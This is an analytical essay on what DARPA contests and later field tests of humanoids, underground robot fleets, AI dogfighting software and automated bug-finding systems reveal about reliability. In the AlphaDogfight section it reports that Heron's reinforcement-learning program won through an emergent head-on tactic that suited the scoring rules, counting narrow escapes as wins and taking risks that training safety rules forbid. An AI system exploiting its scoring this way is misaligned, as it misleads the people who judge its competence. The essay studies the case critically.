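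Atkeson and colleagues wrote that the dominant messages from the challenge, that robots are slow, can't do much and fall down, were "superficial". They did not dispute these messages, but objected that the videos left out the successes and did not explain the failures. Most of the humanoids did fall, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

They had a point, because a compilation of falls is a selection of runs, just like a company's best video, and measures reliability no better. It also draws attention to legs and balance, although the researchers had come to think that preventing operator errors was the cheapest way to improve performance. Viewers who saw only the falls would have underestimated what the robots could do with help. KAIST's winning run, seen by itself, would have led anyone who didn't know about the garage to overestimate what the robots could do alone.

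Atkeson and colleagues were equally critical of their own field, writing that roboticists had made many convincing videos, yet most robots performed poorly "in a situation where the researchers did not control the test". IHMC and WPI-CMU, they added, had skipped most of the tasks at DARPA's rehearsal because the rules banned safety ropes and the teams feared that a fall would wreck their robots. They saw this lack of faith as a bad sign for using humanoids in the near future. Pratt was more optimistic, and expected the contest to bring within reach advances that had been 10 to 15 years away.

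### Back to Fukushima, and back to the door

In November 2024, the owner of the Fukushima plant, TEPCO, used a remotely controlled telescopic rod to recover its first sample of melted fuel from a damaged reactor. The sample weighed less than a gram, but recovering it was one of the most important robotic jobs at the plant in the decade after the contest. The job needed a tool that could fit through one particular opening rather than a humanoid, whereas the contest had tested general-purpose machines in a mock-up built for people. DARPA's next contest for dangerous places, the Subterranean Challenge of 2021, tested exploration and mapping rather than tool use.

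IHMC kept working on humanoids, and Calvert's dissertation gives a rare view of one laboratory's progress over eleven years, using doors as a benchmark. In 2015, WPI-CMU reported that its Atlas took 7 minutes 40 seconds on a door that opened away from it and 9 minutes 23 seconds on one that opened towards it, with a person approving the critical steps. In March 2026, IHMC's robot Alex walked up to similar doors and went through them automatically in 34 and 45 seconds.

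The gain in speed is smaller than those figures suggest, because WPI-CMU's robot was deliberately slow. KAIST's robot took 70 seconds on the door in 2015. NimbRo's took 27 seconds on its second run, though it had wheels and started right in front of the door after a reset. The main change is that the robot now does more of the work by itself. In one test, a person pulled the door shut or held it closed four times while Alex was trying to open it, then stood in the doorway. Alex kept trying, waited for the person to move, and got through in 65 seconds. The scripts of 2015 could not have done that, because they did not use the robot's sensors to check whether an action had worked.

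IHMC also repeated some of its tests. Alex opened one laboratory door 11 times out of 11 and another 12 out of 12, and a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree opened a door 32 times out of 32. By the rule of three, 32 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. Twelve successes are compatible with a rate of up to 22%. An operator was present throughout, each test used a single door, and the researchers stopped before seeing a failure.

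The repeated trials covered opening the door but not walking through it, because walking through was "not yet trustworthy enough to risk the hardware". IHMC had skipped most of DARPA's rehearsal in 2015 for much the same reason.

### Humanoids in factories, warehouses and homes

Humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, according to Sellers (2026) in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, but industry data indicated that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. Sales figures include showroom robots, which provide no evidence of how humanoids perform at work.

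The best-known factory job for a humanoid robot is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025 the robot's maker, Figure, announced that its second model had spent about eleven months there loading sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported totals of more than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts, or about 26 hours a week and 72 parts an hour. This is far more work than any contest has involved, and it was done in a real factory, but the figures come from the company selling the robot.

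These totals also measure output rather than reliability. A robot that placed 99% of its parts correctly would have misplaced about 900 out of 90,000, and the total would not show how often people had stepped in. The same applies to the total from Agility Robotics, which announced that November that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. To work out a failure rate, an outsider would also need the number of dropped loads, stoppages and interventions.

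BMW's later decisions are also useful evidence, because the company can see the failures. It expanded its humanoid trials at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). That suggests the first results were good enough to continue, though eWeek still describes the work as testing.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Audi was testing a humanoid called Agile One, which takes parts from bins and arranges them in the order the assembly line needs. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes the test as a proof of concept in Audi's Production Lab in Ingolstadt. In Koetsier's *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), the president of Hexagon Robotics discusses how to move the company's humanoid, Aeon, beyond pilots and demonstrations.

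Tasks that look trivial can be hard for robots. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric in a clothing factory: too much force distorts the cloth, and too little fails to grip it. Sorting rigid objects at a trade fair does not test this skill. Speed is another obstacle, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (August 2026).

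Figure has also begun to test endurance. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced in October 2026 that a Figure 03, the company's third model, had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas* (2026), Adcock said the test was meant to push the robot until it broke and find faults that short demonstrations miss.

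This is a better test than a highlight film, and nine days of walking compares well with an Atlas that needed repairs every few hours or days. But even if the robot had no failures in those 216 hours, by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as one every 72 hours. The walking conditions were also about as easy as possible. The treadmill was level, a cable supplied the power, and the robot carried nothing, so the test put little strain on the arms, where the Atlas robots often broke down.

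Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different and none is arranged to suit the robot. n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) reports that companies are testing humanoids in households as well as in car plants and logistics firms. It also pictures Tesla's Optimus handing out popcorn at a Christmas market stall in a Berlin shopping centre. In a staged demonstration like this, the robot repeats one movement for a friendly audience, and customers cannot see whether anyone is controlling it.

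1X has been more open about this. When it began taking orders for its household robot, Neo, in October 2025, it told buyers a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried Neo before the launch saw it fetch water and load a dishwasher while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. NimbRo's operator had worn the same kind of headset ten years earlier. Buyers most need to know how many hours of human control Neo requires for each hour of housework, and how quickly that number is falling.

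## The Subterranean Challenge of 2021

The Subterranean Challenge ran from 2018 to 2021. The robots' task was to search a collapsed mine, a damaged underground station or a cave before rescuers went in. One person supervised a whole fleet, often without radio contact, whereas the Robotics Challenge had allowed a large crew for each robot. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, put the programme's cost at $82 million.

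DARPA held the first two rounds in a research mine in Pittsburgh and an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State. The pandemic forced it to run the third, set in caves, in simulation. In *DARPA Prepares for the Subterranean Challenge Final*, Timothy Chung, who ran the contest, told Ackerman that teams had asked why DARPA made the power plant so hard. "The real world is really that hard," Chung said. DARPA had added nothing to the plant, and had even closed some areas to keep robots and staff safe.

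### An hour underground

The final took place in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. DARPA combined tunnel, urban and cave sections into one course with a single entrance. The robots had no GPS, and rock blocked their radio signals. The course had smoke, stairs, loose ground and passages about a metre wide. For the deciding run, DARPA added a mechanism that closed an opening behind a passing robot and an object that fell from the ceiling when a robot came near.

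Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones, gas-filled rooms and heated mannequins representing survivors. Teams earned one point for each report that gave the correct type of object and a location within five metres of its true position. They could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Only the supervisor could communicate with the robots on the course. According to DARPA's *Subterranean Challenge*, a blog from the event, team members first went inside the day after the deciding run, so nobody could pick up a robot that fell.

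DARPA still made the search easier than a real one in some ways. Teams knew the types of object in advance and could train their software to recognise them. Reflective markers at the entrance gave every robot the same starting point for its map.

The teams also had two 30-minute preliminary runs, which rescuers at a collapsed mine would not get. DARPA rearranged the course afterwards and banned the use of earlier maps, but people remembered the hazards. The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lost a four-legged robot on the same stretch of train tracks in both preliminary runs. In the deciding run, its supervisor kept a robot away from the tracks.

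### A tie at 23 points

| Team | Points out of 40 |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies from Europe and the United States, tied with CSIRO in the official scores (DARPA, 2021). DARPA broke the tie in favour of the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS won $2 million and CSIRO $1 million. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023), CSIRO's account of its entry, describes the margin as one minute, one centimetre or one extra report.

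A margin this small cannot show which fleet was better. If each object were an independent trial with the same chance of success, luck alone would typically move a score of 23 up or down by about three points. The ranking also depended on what DARPA chose to count. According to the organisers' later analysis, which Kottege and colleagues summarise, CSIRO mapped the most ground, made the most accurate map and had the highest share of correct reports.

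A single run could also go badly for a strong team. CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had won the 2020 stage of the contest. In one of its half-hour preliminary runs it scored 11 points, more than CERBERUS or CSIRO scored in any of theirs. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoSTAR's robots then had locomotion hardware failures during the deciding hour-long run, and the team finished fifth. Before the event, Chung had defended the single run, arguing that "there is no second chance" in real operations.

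Even the best teams failed to correctly report 17 of the 40 objects. Of CSIRO's 17, its robots never passed nine, passed three without detecting them, and detected five that the team could not report in time or locate accurately enough. A rescue team could have used such a search to decide where to go first, but not to conclude that a mine was empty.

### Six breakdowns in ten outings

A reader of CSIRO's account can follow each of the team's ground robots through all three runs. Bluey and Bingo were Spots, four-legged machines made by Boston Dynamics. Rat and Bear ran on tracks.

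| Robot | First preliminary (30 min) | Second preliminary (30 min) | Deciding run (60 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluey | Fell within 10 minutes | Not used | Fell at about 40 minutes |
| Bingo | Not used | Slipped at about 8 minutes | Fell at 22 minutes |
| Rat | Finished | Stopped with a suspected motor fault | Lost a track at about 28 minutes |
| Bear | Finished | Finished | Finished |

The Spots fell four times in four outings. The tracked robots were slower and less agile, but they broke down in only two of six outings. CSIRO's supervisor used the Spots to scout ahead because they could climb stairs and cover ground quickly.

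In the deciding run, the four robots worked for at most 22, 28, 40 and 60 minutes before they stopped or time ran out. That makes three failures in 150 robot-minutes, or one every 50 minutes. At a constant rate, the chance that a robot would last the full hour is

e^(−60/50) ≈ 30%

Three failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 17 minutes to four hours. But if each robot has a 30% chance of lasting the hour and failures are independent, at least one of four robots would last the hour about 76% of the time. A fleet can therefore complete a search even when no single robot is reliable enough to complete it alone.

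However, the failures were not independent. A moving obstacle had already closed one of the two routes by which Bear could carry a drone to a large cavern at the end of the cave section. Rat then lost a track in a narrow tunnel and blocked the other. Bear had to give up its drone and squeeze through the cave. It reached Bluey's radio range in the last minutes and relayed the object report that tied the score.

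An obstacle moved and blocked the path of ANYmal 1, one of CERBERUS's four-legged robots. The robot's software issued a command to retrace its steps, which only the supervisor could cancel. But the robot was out of radio contact, so the supervisor did not know it was stuck and still working, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. Another robot, ANYmal 4, got stuck in the same way within radio range, and the supervisor freed it with a new command.

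The team's four walking robots operated for slightly less than half of their combined time on the course, based on the figures Tranzatto and colleagues give for each robot. For some of the remaining time, the robots were waiting rather than broken down.

Errors in estimated position did less damage. Without GPS, a robot works out where it is by adding up its own movements, and small errors accumulate. The average error of CERBERUS's robots ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, well within the five-metre limit. At one point drift raised a robot's map of the ground to knee height, and the robot could not plan a path until its software reset the map. The team's system for combining all the robots' maps made errors at the entrance to the urban section because the walls there were bare, and the supervisor mostly stopped using it. An hour's search is a mild test of drift, and Kottege and colleagues caution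 that their own method of correcting it might not be enough on larger or longer missions.

### One supervisor

The robots did much more on their own than those in the Robotics Challenge. CSIRO's supervisor drove the two Spots by joystick for less than 2% of the deciding run, and the tracked robots for 13% and 17%. For most of the rest of the run, the robots chose their own paths, though often towards a place or within an area the supervisor had picked.

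More human control was not always safer. In 2020, several of CSIRO's tracked robots rolled over during tests in Queensland caves, mostly when an operator took over and forced a robot to go somewhere its software had blocked it from going.

Much of the supervisor's work was checking what the robots reported finding. CSIRO's robots sent 203 reports in the hour, and 174 were wrong. The team had trained its detector on more than 30,000 images from twelve locations, but the course looked different from all twelve. In the first preliminary run, robots detecting parts of themselves caused about a quarter of the false reports.

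CERBERUS also lost time because it had set its robots to report carbon dioxide at half the concentration that DARPA specified, to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. He spent the last seven minutes choosing which finds to submit and gave the robots no new places to explore.

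Overload also meant that the supervisor had time to place only three of the eight relays that the team's robots could drop to extend the radio network. Tranzatto and colleagues add that so few were placed partly because the robots were reliable enough to explore alone for several minutes and come back with their results. But ANYmal 1 never came back, and more relays might have let the supervisor find out why.

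DARPA's limit of one supervisor therefore exposed a demand on human attention that large crews had masked in the 2015 contest. A human check can make a poor detector usable, as it did for CSIRO, but each false report takes the supervisor's attention away from robots that may need help.

### The simulated caves

DARPA ran a parallel contest in which teams supplied only software. Open Robotics built the simulator, and its *DARPA SubT Final Competition* says the virtual courses reproduced the real contest "in almost every detail". The courses included weak radio signals and rockfalls triggered by passing robots. Four teams entered both finals.

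| Team | Physical final | Virtual final |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 18 points, 3rd | 30 points, 7th |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 points, 6th | 215 points, 2nd |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 points, joint 7th | 212 points, 3rd |
| Robotika | 2 points, joint 7th | 135 points, 5th |

The points are on different scales because the virtual final added up results from eight simulated worlds, but the team that did best with real robots did worst in simulation. Four teams are too few to prove that simulation results are misleading, especially as the teams' resources differed. DARPA funded MARBLE's physical entry but not its virtual one, while Coordinated Robotics paid for both of its own entries. Coordinated Robotics steered its real robots one at a time by video at the power plant in 2020, after only four months of preparation. Its later virtual result shows that it could write good search software, which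 is only part of what a working fleet needs.

Dynamo, a team of one person, won the virtual final with 223 points. Neither CERBERUS nor CSIRO took part, so it is unknown whether the approach that won underground would also have won in simulation. The virtual and physical fleets looked very different. Of the 58 robots in the virtual final, 37 were drones. In the deciding physical run, drones contributed none of the 46 points that CERBERUS and CSIRO scored between them. CERBERUS's drone explored the top of the staging area instead of the course, and a safety pilot had to land it. CSIRO launched one drone only to get it off the back of another robot, Bear, and it hovered in a cavern that the team had already searched. An earlier CSIRO drone had crashed after sucking in debris.

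Kottege and colleagues found simulation essential for developing their software, but it left out some of their worst problems. It modelled radio traffic poorly, and their computers could not simulate the whole fleet at once, so faults appeared when all the robots ran together. Motors also burned out on the real tracked robots, which were designed for teleoperation, because the autonomous software sometimes kept spinning a track that had lost its grip.

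Field practice also had gaps. CERBERUS spent 86 days testing at 15 sites in four countries. CSIRO tested every week, largely in an artificial tunnel at its own site, and later concluded that its strengths and weaknesses matched the places it could visit regularly. It had no regular access to a site where radio signals behaved as they do underground, so it never trusted its robots to choose autonomously where to drop relays.

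The virtual final measured consistency better than the physical one because it tested teams in eight worlds instead of on a single course. Testing in several worlds can distinguish teams that do well everywhere from those that happen to suit one layout. However, the virtual final measured the consistency of the teams' software rather than of their robots.

### After the contest

Chung told Communications of the ACM before the final that people elsewhere had already adopted software from the challenge, such as a program that brightens dark images. That program is useful, but it does much less than a fleet of robots that can search a mine.

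Most of the robots themselves were already commercial products before the contest. CSIRO had planned to build its own six-legged robot but switched to commercial machines because it could not match their engineering. Its partner Emesent already sold the navigation software that flew the team's drones. Because such products were already on sale, their later sales would not show that the contest had predicted anything.

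Rescue was slower to change. When an apartment building collapsed in Florida three months before the final, responders used drones and police bomb-disposal robots rather than an autonomous fleet. That December, CSIRO's *Robots to the rescue in hazardous environments* (2021) suggested that teams of robots could be doing such work "within the next few years". CU Boulder's *Failure is Not an Option* (2023), an announcement from the university that led MARBLE, called the number of places using robots for dull, dirty and dangerous tasks "uninspiring". The follow-on work described in CU Boulder's *Building next generation autonomous robots to serve humanity* (2023) was research and further competitions, including one on mapping with drones for emergency services.

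None of these accounts, which end in 2023, records how often an autonomous fleet has completed a search in a working mine or at a real disaster, or how many robots it lost. This public evidence is too limited to show whether the harder test predicted later use better than DARPA's earlier contests had.

The contest was more informative about reliability, at least for readers who looked beyond the scores. Teams lost no points for losing a robot, so the results table does not show how many broke down. CSIRO, for example, tied for first place with only one of its four ground robots still moving.

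## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, used a simulator to test whether software could learn to win a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. DARPA wanted an answer early because it was starting Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme meant to build pilots' trust in such software. DARPA later put similar software into a real fighter jet, whereas the underground contest held separate finals for simulated and physical robots.

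### Five fights against one pilot

Eight teams spent less than a year developing programs to fly a simulated F-16. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator, streamed the three-day final online because of the pandemic. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's own account, reports that Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the deciding round. Heron's program then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, starting from neutral positions at various altitudes.

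Banger had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He survived longer in each successive fight but never hit his opponent.

Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, according to its developers' paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). That makes it unlikely that Heron's program won by luck. But five fights are too few to show reliably how often a program would lose. A program that lost 45% of its fights would still have a 5% chance of winning five in a row. Heron's program had just lost four of its 20 fights against Lockheed Martin's.

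The ranking also depended partly on when the final was held. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the pandemic had delayed the final by four months. Heron had a big lead in April, but rivals then caught up, and Darcey did not know whether Heron would have won in June or July.

### Training by trial and error

The leading programs used reinforcement learning. At each step, the program receives data about the fight, sets the controls and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to favour actions that lead to a high total reward. The simulator ran faster than real time and crashes did no damage, so a program could practise far more than any pilot.

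Heron based its programs' reward mainly on how directly the aircraft pointed at its opponent and how far away the opponent was. The programs fought each other in a league, and the company kept the winners. By Darcey's count, the program Heron entered had accumulated 31 years of simulated flight.

Heron's program won the contest by shooting while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, a tactic nobody at Heron had programmed. Darcey thinks the tactic emerged because the programs had become so good at conventional maneuvers that their fights often ended in draws. Programs that took the head-on shot won more often. Heron's program could also get behind an opponent that avoided the head-on pass.

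The tactic suited the scoring rules. Each aircraft began with a stock of "health", and a program won when its opponent's health reached zero, however little of its own remained. Pope and colleagues write that their program usually failed to survive the first head-on exchange with Heron's, and that Heron's often finished with little health left. The 16–4 score therefore counted narrow escapes as full wins. The difference between a narrow win and a comfortable one would matter a great deal to an air force, because a real aircraft that barely survives may be unable to fight again the next day.

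### What the simulator left out

| Simplification | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Exact data on the opponent's position, speed and orientation | Finding and tracking an aircraft with imperfect sensors |
| Guns only, with no simulated bullets | Missiles, and the flight and scatter of real bullets |
| One opponent and no wingmen | Choosing between targets and working with other pilots |
| No danger of a real crash | The risk of dying in a collision |
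| No duty to follow training safety rules | Limits on close passes and on the angle for firing the gun |

The first simplification drew the most criticism. According to Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, noted that pilots never have perfect information about both aircraft in real combat. The organisers tried to give Banger comparable information. His virtual-reality headset showed an icon pointing to his opponent when it was out of view, and flashed red when he was under fire. But he had to interpret these cues while flying, whereas the program received exact numbers.

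The gun was also unrealistically easy to use. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a two-degree cone extending from the attacker's nose and 500 to 3,000 feet away, with more damage at closer range. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Mock credited the program with "superhuman aiming ability", but the program only had to point the aircraft precisely, not predict where a bullet and a turning aircraft would meet.

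The simulator accepted commands 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. This made the software about ten times faster than a person who needs a few tenths of a second to react. That advantage is much smaller than Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested when it also credited the software with making adjustments on a "nanosecond level".

The effect of the safety rules is harder to judge. Air Force training instructions set limits such as not passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. Heron's program stayed within the forces that a real F-16 can withstand, but it did not have to follow these rules. Banger began by following them and became more flexible in later fights. A pilot might still follow them out of habit in a war, in which case some of the program's advantage would be real. But the rules exist because close passes are dangerous, and that danger was absent in the simulator.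 The 5–0 score does not show how much of the program's success came from better flying and how much from taking risks that a person would refuse.

Heron's program fought alone, so it did not have to work with a human wingman. It could not accept any input from a person. Darcey expected it to have trouble in a two-against-two fight, because it would act as if its wingman would make the same head-on passes, and "a human's not going to do that".

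Darcey readily agreed that the software had a great advantage over the pilot. He thought the purpose was to show that people should take the technology seriously. DARPA was also fairly careful in its announcement, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), where the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the software had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment".

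### Into a real F-16

Software of this kind first flew a full-size fighter in early December 2022, a little over two years after the simulated win. The aircraft was the Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Four organisations supplied different programs, including Shield AI, which had announced its purchase of Heron in July 2021.

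DARPA had planned to fly small drones first, but was able to skip that stage partly because the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take control. This saved a year or more. The opponents and weapons in those first flights were still simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

Even moving a program between computers could change its behaviour. Pope and colleagues found that identical software with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor. The differences were around one part in a million, but they built up as the program issued 50 commands a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so it retrained its program with fewer decimal places to make the results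 more consistent. A win rate measured on one computer might therefore not apply to the computer installed in an aircraft.

Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations also lacked rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added these rules before the live dogfights. Hefron's account seems to conflict with the magazine's report that Heron's program had respected the F-16's limits in 2020, though the two statements may refer to different simulations or different limits.

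In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. It first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met the other aircraft nose to nose. The Air Force account *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first tests of their kind in the air.

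The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to a Defense Department update reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine instead says all 21 came before the dogfights. Across the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight.

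Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights and could switch off the software. Kohler reports that they never had to during those engagements, and Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. The software also followed human norms for safe flight throughout, according to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense described in 2024. That was a stricter standard than the simulated contest had set.

### Which results are missing

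Air Force and DARPA officials did not say who won and withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Hefron argued that the question of who won missed the point, because the main aim had been to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat.

There are a few indirect clues to how the software performed in the 2023 flights. Hefron said that it consistently beat human pilots in simulations. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". But he did not give a score, and outsiders can't judge his claim without knowing how DARPA structured the test. The public could see the result and most of the simplifications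 of the 2020 trials, but not the score or full conditions of the 2023 flights, which were much closer to real combat.

The public safety record covers only 21 flights. If the software completed all of them without a pilot taking over, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as 13% of flights at the 95% confidence level. That bound also assumes that the software stayed the same, but engineers rewrote it between flights and sometimes switched versions in the air. A flight without a takeover shows only that the pilots saw no need to intervene, not that the software fought well, because it could have lost every dogfight without endangering the aircraft.

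### A good forecast of flight

The simulated win was a good forecast that software could fly a real fighter. Such software flew real aircraft against simulated opponents within 28 months of the win and against a human pilot within 37. In September 2020, Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, said a contest with full-size aircraft would take place in 2024, so the first live dogfights came slightly early.

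Several things made that forecast easier than predicting driverless taxis. The government controlled the budget, the aircraft and the test range, and did not need to persuade customers or regulators. The simulator modeled in detail how an F-16 flies, and flying was the skill that had to transfer to the real aircraft. Above all, safety pilots could correct dangerous mistakes, so the software did not have to be reliable enough to fly alone.

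Javorsek was far more cautious about ordinary use. On the day of Heron's win, he estimated that even a perfect, finished system would take about ten years to reach a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16. He expected the technology to appear first in uncrewed aircraft or as a more advanced autopilot. Those ten years have not yet passed, but his distinction between flying a test aircraft and equipping a fleet has held up well.

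### Test flights and combat aircraft in 2026

Kendall said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In May 2024, he rode in the X-62A himself to publicly show his confidence in the technology. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025.

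These aircraft will need skills that the contest did not test, including working with human pilots. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that dogfighting had been "the problem to solve" so that in-flight testing of autonomous software could begin. A dogfighting record, even if the Air Force published it, would therefore not show how reliably the new aircraft could carry out their other missions.

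In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program had flown an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. The aircraft is one of several in VENOM, a joint project based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the aircraft were flying with pilots. The equipment no longer depends on a single specially built jet, and a larger group of aircraft could supply many more hours of data. But these are test aircraft under human supervision, and a squadron would not send them into combat.

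One of the simulator's greatest simplifications in 2020 was that it gave each program its opponent's exact position. The X-62A has also begun to work without that information, relying instead on an infrared sensor that measures a real aircraft's heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that software used the sensor's data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. The targets included a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026).

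Even if the 27 intercepts came from only 27 attempts, the failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Guiding an aircraft into position behind or beside a target is also only part of a fight. An enemy would try to hide from the sensor, escape or shoot first.

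## The cyber contests of 2016 and 2025

DARPA first tested its dogfighting software in a simulator, where crashes did no damage. A program that looks for security flaws can safely practise on real programs, because its task involves only software. DARPA held two contests for such programs. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, they searched code written only for the event. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, they searched widely used open-source software with the help of language models, which makes it the closest precedent for today's AI agents.

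### Finding, proving and repairing a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake that lets an unusual input make a program crash, reveal private data or otherwise misbehave. A machine can look for flaws by fuzzing, which means trying huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for a crash. Symbolic execution is a slower, more precise method that works out mathematically which inputs would reach a particular part of the code. A language model can also read the code and suggest where a mistake is likely.

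The machine proves that a flaw exists by supplying an input that triggers it, which anyone can confirm by running the program on that input. It then changes the code so that the input does no harm, and checks that the program still works.

Failed attempts do much less harm when searching for flaws than when repairing them. Many attempts, each with a small chance of success, can make an unreliable winner look good in a crowded race, but they are an advantage in a search because a failed attempt uses only computing time and the proof shows which attempt worked. A bad repair can break a working program, and it may pass the same checks as a good one.

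### An operating system made for the contest

DARPA hoped the 2016 contest would "bring automation research out of the lab and into the field". But the contest ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for it. Programs ask an operating system for services through system calls, and Linux has hundreds of them. DECREE had seven, according to LegitBS's *Running Intel PIN on DECREE Challenge Binaries*, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. DECREE also lacked threads, which let a program do several things at once, as the security company Trail of Bits noted in *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016). The simplification made the challenge feasible, according to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*, and the contest's programs were still much more sophisticated than toy examples.

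In the qualifying round in June 2015, each machine had 24 hours to find and fix flaws in 131 deliberately insecure programs. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's machine found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94. The company took this as proof that software could do a talented auditor's work. But the machine came ninth and missed the final because of what the company called a "fatal flaw".

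Seven machines competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The teams installed their systems the night before, and people made no decisions after that. An air gap cut the machines off from outside help, so the contest was much stricter about autonomy than the Robotics Challenge a year earlier. In each round, a machine could attack its rivals' programs and replace its own with repaired versions. DARPA then gave every machine's repairs to the others, which could study or copy them.

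Mayhem won the $2 million first prize for ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. The scoring penalised repairs that broke a program or slowed it down. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains that Mayhem might therefore leave a flaw alone if a repair would slow the program by more than 5%. Brumley, who runs ForAllSecure, thinks this kind of judgement mattered as much as the ability to find flaws.

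### Third place for doing nothing

DARPA published the data from every round. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) used it to estimate what a machine would have scored if it had left every program unchanged.

| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Perfect play (imaginary) | 568,800 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| No action at all (imaginary) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
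| The other four finalists | 236,248 to 251,759 |

Five of the seven finalists did worse than a machine that did nothing. Mechanical Phish, which came third, won $750,000.

The estimate may overstate the idle machine's score. Some attacks may have scored nothing because every finalist had already repaired the flaw, but they would have worked against a machine that made no repairs. Each such case would lower the idle machine's score by 100 points, and it would take 41 of them, out of more than 1,400 scored program-rounds, to put it below Mechanical Phish. Its third place is therefore uncertain, but most finalists clearly gained little or nothing from their repairs.

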